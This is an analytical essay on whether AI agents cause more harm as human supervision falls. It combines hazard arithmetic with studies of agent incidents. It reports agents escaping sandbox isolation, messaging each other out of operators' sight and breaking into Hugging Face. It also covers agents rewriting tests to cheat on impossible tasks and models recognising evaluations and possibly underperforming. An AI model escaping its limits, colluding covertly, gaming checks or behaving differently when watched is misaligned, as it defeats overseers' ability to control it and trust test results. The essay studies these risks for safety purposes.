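The total probability that the run ends on a given attempt is *h* = *s* + *g* + *e* + *d*. The agent is still running after *t* − 1 attempts with probability (1 − *h*)^(*t* − 1), so the chance that it first oversteps its limits on attempt *t* is *e* times that. If the rates stay constant, adding this up over *K* attempts gives the probability of an out-of-scope act:

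(*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*]

The bracketed term is the chance that the run has ended by attempt *K*, and *e*/*h* is the share of endings that are bad. If a run can end only by overstepping, *h* equals *e* and the formula reduces to the checkpoint arithmetic.

As an invented example, suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 0.1% chance of overstepping (*e* = 0.001), a 1% chance of stopping safely and a 5% chance of completing the task, with a limit of 100 attempts. The total *h* is 0.061, and the formula gives about a 1.6% chance of an out-of-scope act. If the task is impossible, *h* drops to 0.011 and that chance rises to about 6%, because the agent keeps trying for longer, even though it is no more likely to overstep on any single attempt.

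| Situation | *h* | One agent, 100 attempts | One agent, no limit | At least one of 50 independent agents, 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible task | 0.061 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 56% |
| Impossible task | 0.011 | 6.1% | 9.1% | 96% |
| Impossible task, and the agent never stops by itself | 0.001 | 9.5% | 100% | 99% |
| Impossible task, with a monitor that ends 5% of runs at each attempt | 0.061 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 56% |

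The third row shows that an agent that can neither finish nor stop will eventually overstep, however small *e* is. Giving it an acceptable way to give up may help a lot. Bouke cites a benchmark of impossible coding tasks in which GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% when it could flag a task for a human. It isn't clear whether the model stopped sooner or became less inclined to cheat.

Human involvement affects several parts of the formula. Someone who watches the run and can end it adds to *d*, as in the last row, but someone who only reads the logs afterwards doesn't affect that run. The agent has more reason to stop and ask if a person will answer its questions. Bouke also splits *e* into the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. Wider permissions raise the second, and halving either one halves *e*. An operator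 can also cap the number of attempts. At the rates used here, the risk on an impossible task stays below 5% only if the cap is 72 or lower.

The 96% figure for 50 agents holds only if they are independent, which copies of one model may not be. Bouke points out that a shared model, a shared environment or the difficulty of a common task can make their runs go wrong together even if the agents never communicate. If all 50 always did the same thing, the chance of at least one overstepping would fall to 6%, but all 50 would then overstep at once. With independent agents, about three of the 50 would overstep on average.

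The assumption of constant rates is also doubtful. An agent may be more likely to break the rules after 80 failures than after two, or when it knows it has only a few attempts left. Agents that share what they find may change one another's rates. The formula also counts all out-of-scope acts equally, from a harmless test message to the theft of a customer database. Bouke audited 102 evaluations and found none that recorded everything the full model requires, so nobody can yet fill in all the rates for a real agent from published results. For now, the formula is mainly useful for showing which changes matter and in which direction.

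### When taking people out lowers the risk

Removing people from a process can also make it safer, because people make mistakes. The Knight loss, for example, began when a technician overlooked a server. The safest design often includes machines that overrule or replace human judgement, as an automatic brake does.

A reviewer prevents some harm and causes some. In the checkpoint example, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the errors prevents about one error every 735 steps. If they introduce errors more often than that, such as by "correcting" something that was right, the task is safer without them. If the agent improves until it makes only one error in a thousand steps, the reviewer prevents about one error every 7,350 steps, and can do more harm than good even if they introduce errors much less often. The case for removing people therefore gets stronger as agents get more accurate. However,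 this treats all errors as equally serious, and a reviewer who misses most small mistakes may still be worth keeping if they reliably catch the disastrous ones.

Removing a person can also lower risk if something better does the same job. Anthropic ran the dangerous commands from its experiment through the automated check that now replaces most permission requests in Claude Code, and the check blocked 89% of them. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that the check had allowed. Using both would have caught just under 90%. Approval by another AI system doesn't count as human involvement under the definition used here, so the check makes the agent more autonomous. If the result holds outside the experiment, the check also lowers the risk.

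The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But an AI model graded the sessions, and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work because users chose their own mode. The block rate from the experiment also doesn't account for false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would score 100%.

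The third case is a failure too fast for anyone to handle. Bainbridge wrote that a process that can fail within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. In Bainbridge's view, if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. Knight had no automatic cut-off, which would have helped it more than extra staff watching the screen. The account where its unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the firm had not linked the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Its main monitoring tool relied entirely on people, who had to know the limits by heart.

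None of these cases supports removing people without putting anything in their place. In Anthropic's experiment, the gain came from a better safeguard, and at Knight it would have come from the cut-off the firm lacked. Anthropic's automated check also has some of the weaknesses described above. Every user relies on the same check, so a command that gets past it once may get past it everywhere. Even after improvements, it missed 7% of the actions that outside testers designed to fool it. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

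People also do things no designer planned for. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge's article, criticises human-performance specialists for treating variability in how people perform as a liability to control or remove. It argues that few of the specialists' solutions would work without people's ability to adapt. A tired reviewer who approves a dangerous command departs from the procedure, and so does an operator who improvises a way out of an emergency. An experiment with one planted command per session can measure the reviewer's kind of lapse but not the operator's improvisation.

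The effect of removing people may also change over time. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. If a company stops asking staff for routine approvals because they were doing them badly, it will still need someone to take over when the automated check fails, and that person will have had less practice.

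## Whether measured harm rises with autonomy

There are good reasons to expect agents to cause more harm when they work with less supervision. To check whether they do, researchers would have to count both the harms and the occasions on which harm could have happened, at more than one level of autonomy. Hardly any published data include both counts.

Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, considered how handing more control to an AI model affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, but did not measure harm. Some risks are *inherent*: they come from the model itself and exist at every level of autonomy. For example, a language model may produce false statements whether or not it can act on them. Autonomy *amplifies* other risks. An agent that manages someone's calendar, contacts and messages can leak far more than one that drafts a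 single email. For some values the effects are *countervailing*, because autonomy brings benefits as well as risks. An agent that handles whole tasks saves its user time, but the user may lose that time again fixing a chain of errors.

A risk can be both inherent and amplified. An inaccurate model gives a wrong answer when it only writes text, may pick the wrong tool when it can use tools, and compounds its errors when it works through many steps.

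In the main text of their paper, Mitchell and colleagues say autonomy amplifies the risk for nine values and has countervailing effects for five. The appendix gives the same totals but swaps equity and humanlikeness, which suggests that the labels depend heavily on judgement. The researchers assigned the labels by collecting statements about agents from research papers, industry surveys, case studies, news articles and marketing, and then reasoning about each value. They didn't count harms, so their conclusion that risks to people increase with autonomy is a prediction. It concerns what the software controls more than how closely people supervise it.

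In 1980, American warning computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. Human checks can clearly be very useful, but we can't tell from one case how often people catch errors or cause them.

### How people use agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the largest set of measurements. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made by software that its customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a program or sending an email. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk, meaning the harm that could follow if something went wrong, and for autonomy, meaning how independently of human instructions the software seemed to be acting. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

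| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building disguised back doors to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing bug fixes on live websites | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
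| Checking that computer systems were working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Few groups scored high on both risk and autonomy. The back doors are an exception, but Anthropic believes many of the riskiest calls came from security tests. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample.

These figures are fairly reassuring about how people were using agents in late 2025 and early 2026. They don't show whether autonomy causes harm, because the risk score measures what could go wrong, not what did. People also choose how much autonomy to allow. Letting an agent handle medical records unsupervised might be dangerous, but if people supervise it closely on that task and let it send reminders alone, risk will look unrelated to autonomy across tasks, or even lower where autonomy is higher.

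However, people sometimes supervise complex work less closely than simple work. Claude found signs of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps.

The 73% figure is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's ratings by hand, the ratings of "no human involved" were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes marked a human as involved when none was. On the other hand, customers may review an agent's work later in ways Anthropic can't see. Anthropic also had to rate each call separately, so it would have missed any harm from a series of individually harmless actions.

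Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code. It measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth didn't jump when new models came out, so better models are unlikely to be the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent with more ambitious work.

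People who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

This is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many harms were prevented. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give Claude harder tasks.

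The closest thing to a measured outcome comes from the use of Claude Code by Anthropic's own staff. From August to December, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the product also improved over those months, and people may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

### The Hugging Face incident

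In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Mitchell and colleagues worked there when they wrote their paper. The harm in this case is well documented, but it is hard to work out how many chances for harm there were.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending a total of six days at the company. Two work at METR and one at Redwood Research, which both study AI safety.

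OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure the full extent of its models' ability to exploit security flaws. It meant each agent to work in isolation, but the agents found a way to leave one another messages, bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet, and used login details they had found online to get into Hugging Face's systems. There they ran their own code, collected more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

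Its report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible training task tried to reach the internet through an internal service and failed |
| 13 May | Agents began to find and answer notes that other agents had left in that service |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
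| 5 July | OpenAI took the compromised service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the attack to its agents and began to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI made its role public |

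Accounts differ on when the incident began, but the differences don't affect the date of the break-in. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI started the relevant tests on 8 July, but a footnote in the copy METR (2026) published gives 7 July. The report covers 26 June to 13 July, including earlier warning signs, while a summary by Greenblatt (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. Bouke dates the event to May, when the first notes appeared.

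The agents were highly autonomous in the sense used here, since nobody approved their individual steps. Staff did investigate the alert on 27 June, but they let the test continue after seeing that agents were using the service as a message board. In July, OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack a week after the break-in ended. More observers would have helped only if they had understood what they saw and acted sooner.

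Automatic safeguards might have helped more. OpenAI later built a test of how often agents attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, agents using the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product did this less than 1% as often as agents in a typical research set-up. OpenAI also found that its automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The company has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, but if these results hold, the danger came from a lack of automatic safeguards as well as a lack of human oversight.

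The agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Bouke reads the company's chart as showing almost no participation at the three lowest of seven settings and about 7% at the highest. This is consistent with risk building up over a run, as in the hazard formula. But an agent that can reason for longer may also be more capable, and the chart can't separate the two effects.

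Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the board and no more than 3.5% took part in the attack. But of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% joined. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but reasoned that it would help the other agents. The runs were therefore far from independent, and multiplying a single agent's risk by the number of agents would have given a poor forecast.

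The two reports differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking online for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that learning how to fool the scoring program mattered more, because many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. Neither report confirms the other. The outside researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and they relied on transcripts that OpenAI supplied. They took no payment, though METR estimates they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

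### Impossible tasks and open boundaries

Bouke audited 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which agents exceeded their approved limits or tried to. In 20 of them, the agent had some effect outside those limits. The other two were designed experiments whose effects stayed inside a sealed environment. Twelve incidents arose in evaluations, six in internal tests and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. Only one occurred in ordinary deployment, when an agent deleted a live database in July 2025.

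In 19 of the 22 cases, an environment that its operators had meant to isolate had a way out to the internet. This is some evidence that poor isolation is to blame, but an agent can't affect the outside world unless some boundary fails, so a collection of cases with outside effects will nearly always contain failed boundaries. The reports rarely include the number of attempts that the boundaries stopped.

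*The Missing Boundary* (2026), an experiment that Bouke cites, provides better evidence. The researchers varied whether the limits in an agent's instructions had become weaker and whether the agent had an opportunity to exceed them. Agents overstepped in 55% of runs when both conditions held, and in less than 10% under every other combination. In a further set of cases, restoring the original limits reduced the rate from 62% to zero. The researchers didn't vary the amount of human supervision, so agents with similar autonomy can be very dangerous or nearly harmless depending on their instructions and surroundings.

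At least six of the 22 incidents involved a task that the agent couldn't complete within its limits. The Hugging Face tests allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. They contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

Suppose the agents discussed 100 tasks. Then 93 of the 198 never-solved tasks came up, or 47%, compared with seven of the 700 that some model had solved, or 1%. The ratio is about 47:

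(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The ratio does not depend on the number of tasks discussed, which cancels out. Because 93% is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51.

The ratio counts tasks that came up on the message board, which isn't the same as attacking anyone, and it doesn't show that an agent was 47 times as likely to misbehave on each attempt. An agent that can't finish a task keeps going for longer and has more opportunities to find the board, and nobody has published the number of attempts per task. An unsolved task can also be very hard rather than impossible. Still, a difference this large is hard to dismiss, and it arose between agents that all worked without step-by-step approval.

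Whether an agent stops may matter as much as whether it can finish its task. In 13 of the 22 incidents, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. But Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task with a misconfigured command that didn't work, then tried to give up seven more times. Recording only the outcome would make that agent look more reckless than it was.

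Some of these classifications are not very reliable. A second person independently coded the incidents and agreed with the original coding in 77% of cases on whether the agent had stopped, but in only 55% on whether the task was feasible. Most of the disagreements about feasibility were over whether the report gave enough information to decide.

### Giving agents a way out

Experiments can test the effect of stopping more directly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took coding tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. One altered test accepts a program for recognising prime numbers only if the program treats 7 as not prime. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions over the tests, so any agent that passed had cheated, perhaps by rewriting the test or adding a special rule for 7.

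On these tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% once it could flag a task for a human. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Letting models try again after a failure raised the average rate across all the models from 33% to 38%.

This experiment comes close to testing the claim about autonomy, because the same models did the same tasks with and without the option of turning to a person. But no person ever replied, and flagging a task ended the run, so Zhong and colleagues measured the value of being able to stop, not of supervision. The agents were also told to flag a task if they found errors in it, which may have worked as a hint.

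Changing the prompt's wording alone could have a similar effect. On another set of tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the researchers used a stricter prompt, which also told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, found no cheating. They assigned routine jobs, such as processing refunds and reviewing access rights, to two versions of GPT-5.6. The goal was to complete every item in a queue, which the rules made impossible. In one job, the agent had to set aside an invoice that had no contract, but it also had a forbidden tool that would have pushed the invoice through. No agent used the forbidden tool in 840 runs across 14 jobs, even though no human was supervising.

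A result of zero in 840 runs is consistent with a true rate above zero. The study divides the runs into groups of 84 and 56, for which the true rate could be as high as 3.5% and 5.2% respectively, at 95% confidence. If the 840 runs are similar enough to combine, the limit is about 0.4%. The agent also had less reason to use the tool in most runs, because it learned in only 30 of them, while the item was still open, that doing so would count towards its target. For those 30 runs alone, the limit is nearly 10%.

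These results seem to conflict with the Hugging Face incident, where agents that could reason for longer misbehaved more. Bouke explains this by saying that the office tasks were feasible and the software blocked the forbidden tool. But Xu and Wu describe an agent that couldn't reach its target within the rules and a forbidden tool that would have worked. A more likely explanation is that the rules told the office agents to set a problem item aside, and doing so was the correct answer. The agents in the cybersecurity tests had no comparable option. The office runs were also short, at no more than 32 steps, so there was less time for anything to go wrong.

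### Cars without drivers

Driverless taxis are the strongest challenge to any general rule that harm rises with autonomy. The data on them include crash counts, miles driven and a human record for comparison, all of which the data on AI agents lack.

In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars, over 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025, with those of human drivers. The human rates came from police records for the same places and similar roads and vehicles. The driverless cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for the driverless cars.

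The researchers worked for Waymo, which is a reason for caution, although the crash data came from reports that companies have to file with the federal government. The study also covered too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause less than one over the distance studied.

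The result contradicts the claim that less human involvement always means more harm. It is still consistent with the first premise of the argument, which compares systems that are otherwise equal, because Waymo's cars differ from ordinary cars in more than their autonomy. Waymo replaced the human driver with a system that doesn't drink, tire or look at a phone, and it started in places where it thought the system would work.

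It is uncertain how far this applies to AI agents. A self-driving taxi has a narrow job and a few controls, and it can pull over if it can't reach its destination. It can't pursue its goal by other means, such as breaking into another company's computers. Evidence from driving may therefore apply well to an agent that processes invoices under clear rules, but poorly to one that has been told to achieve a goal and can write its own programs to do so.

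### A narrower claim

The evidence suggests that working without human supervision becomes dangerous when an agent can't finish its task within its limits, has no acceptable way to stop, and is in an environment that lets it exceed those limits. It doesn't support the broader claim that harm rises with autonomy whatever the task. Supervision can help because a person may notice that the task is impossible, end the run, or block the way past the limits. Clear instructions and automatic checks can provide some of the same protection.

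Even the conditional version of the claim hasn't been tested directly. Most of the experiments changed the agent's instructions, options or surroundings but left it unsupervised. Human involvement did differ in the comparison of real Claude Code sessions under manual and automated approval. Results were better under automated approval, but users had chosen their own mode.

It is hard to tell whether harm rises with autonomy, in large part because incident reports describe successful attempts but seldom include how many failed or how many runs passed without trouble. Experiments often omit similar information. Of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit, only 23 distinguished at all between blocked and successful attempts, and 79 didn't separate running out of attempts from other kinds of failure.

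The choice of cases may also mislead. Bouke included only incidents with a primary source, such as a report from the developer or a government body. Companies look hardest for bad behaviour in their own tests, where they may have removed safeguards or set tasks that invite an attack. That could make agents look more dangerous than they are in ordinary use. But a business whose agent corrupts its accounts may never notice, and has little reason to tell anyone if it does. The single incident from deployment could mean that deployed agents rarely cause harm or that the harm rarely becomes public.

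A better test would give the same agent the same tasks under randomly assigned levels of human involvement, from approval of every step to none. It would include some tasks that the agent can't finish and record every attempt the agent makes to exceed the limits set for it, successful or not. The reviewers would have to be people with other work to do, since a reviewer who knows that a dangerous request is coming will probably catch it.

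## What greater capability adds to the risk

A more capable AI agent usually makes fewer mistakes on a given task. People respond by giving it more tasks, including some where a mistake does more harm. Its work also becomes harder to check. A fifty-page contract, for example, takes longer to review than an email and needs a reader who knows the law. Fewer mistakes per task lower the risk, but more tasks, higher stakes and harder checking raise it.

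The result depends on a product:

expected harm = number of tasks × probability of a harmful failure per task × average severity of a failure

Suppose a company replaces the agent that processes its invoices with one that fails a tenth as often. The effect on its losses depends on how it uses the new agent.

| | Invoices a month | Chance of a harmful failure | Average loss per failure | Expected loss a month |
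|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 1,000 | 1% | $100 | $1,000 |
| New agent, used widely | 50,000 | 0.1% | $500 | $25,000 |
| New agent, used cautiously | 3,000 | 0.1% | $100 | $300 |

With wide use, tasks rise fiftyfold and severity fivefold, so expected harm rises 25-fold (50 × 5 ÷ 10). With cautious use, tasks rise threefold and severity stays the same, so expected harm falls by 70% (3 ÷ 10 = 0.3). In general, expected harm rises if the growth in tasks times the growth in severity exceeds the fall in the failure rate.

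A 25-fold rise in the total loss may still be worth accepting. The loss per invoice has halved, from $1 to 50 cents, and if clerks used to process the other 49,000 invoices, they made mistakes too. But someone worried about a rare disaster has reason to care about the total as well as the loss per task.

The probability of a harmful failure is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that nobody catches in time, and that share grows when the agent's work is harder to check. If errors fall from 1% of tasks to 0.1%, but the share that goes uncaught rises from 10% to 50%, harmful failures only halve, from 0.1% of tasks to 0.05%.

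### What someone would have to measure

To know whether greater capability is raising or lowering harm, we would have to count the tasks people delegate, the failures in real use and the loss from each failure, before and after the change. We would also need separate counts for each kind of task, because averages can mislead badly. Suppose an agent does 10,000 routine jobs, with a 0.1% failure rate and $100 at stake in each, and 100 contracts, with a 5% failure rate and $20,000 at stake in each. The expected loss is $101,000, of which $100,000 comes from the five contracts expected to fail. Multiplying all 15 expected failures by the average stake of about $300 would give a loss of only about $4,500.

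OpenAI has shown how a developer can estimate one of these numbers, the failure rate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with those in real use after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

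For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation did better mainly where rates had changed a lot, which is when a forecast is most useful. The main forecasts covered chat, not OpenAI's coding agent or its business customers, and they didn't measure how much damage each failure did. Williams and colleagues also point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

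### Capability and reliability

Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is capable of. Bengio and colleagues describe current capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long tasks. Leading models can pass medical exams, but in one study they cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

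This matters because people tend to judge an AI system as they would judge a person. It is reasonable to trust a doctor who has passed her exams with easier tasks, such as counting. The same inference fails for a system that can do tasks people find hard but may fail at ones they find easy. If people decide what to delegate based on an agent's best work, they may increase the number and stakes of its tasks faster than its failure rate falls.

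Longer tasks widen the gap because failure rates rise with task length. At the 2026 India AI Impact Summit, Bengio said that agents that work for hours or days must be much more reliable before anyone gives them passwords, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*.

### Doing the wrong thing well

An agent can also succeed at something nobody wanted, in which case greater skill makes the result worse. Suppose a phone company tells an agent to reduce the number of complaints. A weak agent sends clumsy apologies, and the complaints continue. A stronger one discovers that complaints fall when customers can't find the complaints page, so it hides the page. This meets the target better than the apologies did but leaves customers worse off.

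*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a system can end up with a wrong goal. In *goal misspecification*, people state the goal badly, as the phone company did. In *goal misgeneralization*, they state it well, but the system learns a different goal that happens to produce the same behaviour in training and safety tests, so the difference appears only when the system is in use.

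They argue that computing power can turn a small ambiguity in safety instructions into a disaster. Suppose one plan in 10,000 exploits a loophole and scores better than any plan that doesn't. A system that considers ten random plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one that exploits the loophole, while a system that considers 100,000 will almost certainly find one and, if it chooses only by score, will choose it.

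On the other hand, more capable systems are better at working out what people mean, so mistakes like deleting every message to clear an inbox should become rarer. But a system can understand a limit and still ignore it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, recognised that they were overstepping.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues say that a loss of control requires a wrong goal, the skill to pursue it, and an environment that gives the system the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that no current system had the capabilities at the level or in the combination required.

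### Models that recognise tests

Developers test a model before release to look for wrong goals and other faults. This works only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it will in use, and models are getting better at telling when they are being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts drawn from a collection of 746 came from tests or from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did best in its family. Google's score, for example, rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

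The trend is less certain than it looks from those numbers. Anthropic's rise from 0.76 to 0.89 is from a small model to a large one, so it reflects size as well as date. The scores also depend on which model produced the real transcripts, since every judge found conversations with Claude more natural than those with other models. Li and colleagues warn that such choices can matter more than the differences between the models if researchers don't control for them.

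OpenAI's results are starker. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 directly, it labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests, and 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

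A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, so Williams and colleagues also examined GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In 1.2% to 26.8% of test runs for scheming and cheating, the model wrote that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone would oversee or score its work in 62% to 76% of the test runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

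Not every developer finds such a gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Beam mentions being tested about as often in safety tests as in ordinary use. The exception is tests in which someone tries to trick Beam into breaking its rules, where the developer thinks noticing the trick may help the model resist it. This is encouraging, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of all six models they examined. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

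A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would because someone is watching, or worse because it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also deliberately do poorly on a test of dangerous skills. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

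Tests could become much less informative if models can recognise them. If a model commits no violations in 1,000 representative test runs, the developer can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below 0.3%. In a worst case, though, the model recognises 99% of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other ten runs are then informative, and the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate in ordinary use is below 26%. Nobody has shown that a model behaves this way consistently. But if more capable models are better at recognising tests, developers will know least about the failure rates of the models that people trust with the most work.

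Replaying real conversations helps because the model sees what a user wrote. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, all three measures of test awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. Agents are harder to test this way because they act on files and websites, and running an untested model on real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The researchers instead had another AI model imitate the tools. When that model had access to the original code and records of past tool use, an AI judge picked its imitations as real 49.5% of the time, about as often as by chance.

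### Keeping capable AI as an adviser

If capability is most dangerous in a system that acts on its own, developers could build very capable systems that only give advice. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky criticised the institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, for neglecting this option. He called such a system a "tool" and gave Google Maps as an example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore.

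Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent using two short programs. Both first calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains the calculation to its user, including the likely effects and the alternatives. He thought a very intelligent tool would be far safer than an equally intelligent agent and nearly as easy to build, since most programs already separated calculating an action from carrying it out. The email assistant that drafts a reply and waits is a tool in this sense.

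But a tool is only as safe as its user's judgement, which can be weak. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, for example, approved most of the dangerous commands. A tool may also recommend that it be allowed to act. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks a tool for the best plan, the most useful resource available may be the tool itself.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues go further than Karnofsky. Unlike his tool, which looks for the best action, their proposed *Scientist AI* would only estimate how likely something is to be true or to happen. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. They propose using it to speed up research, help build more advanced AI safely and act as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's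 next action causes harm, and the system would block the action if that chance were above a limit set by people.

Bengio now co-leads LawZero, a nonprofit developing the idea. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to give such a system hidden goals. The training would teach the system to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. It would also never reward the system for the effects of its answers, so the system would gain nothing by manipulating people.

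The argument rests on assumptions that LawZero proposes to test by experiment, and it doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that someone builds on top of the system. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* is more pessimistic and predicts the same kinds of alignment failure as in agents. The guardrail may be the most practical of the proposed uses, but it is based on the assumption that people will build agents. It could make those agents safer, but it wouldn't keep AI in an advisory role.

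### Why people delegate anyway

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the best-known reply to Karnofsky, argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful. Speeding up one step in a process helps only so much, because the other steps still take time. If a person takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed.

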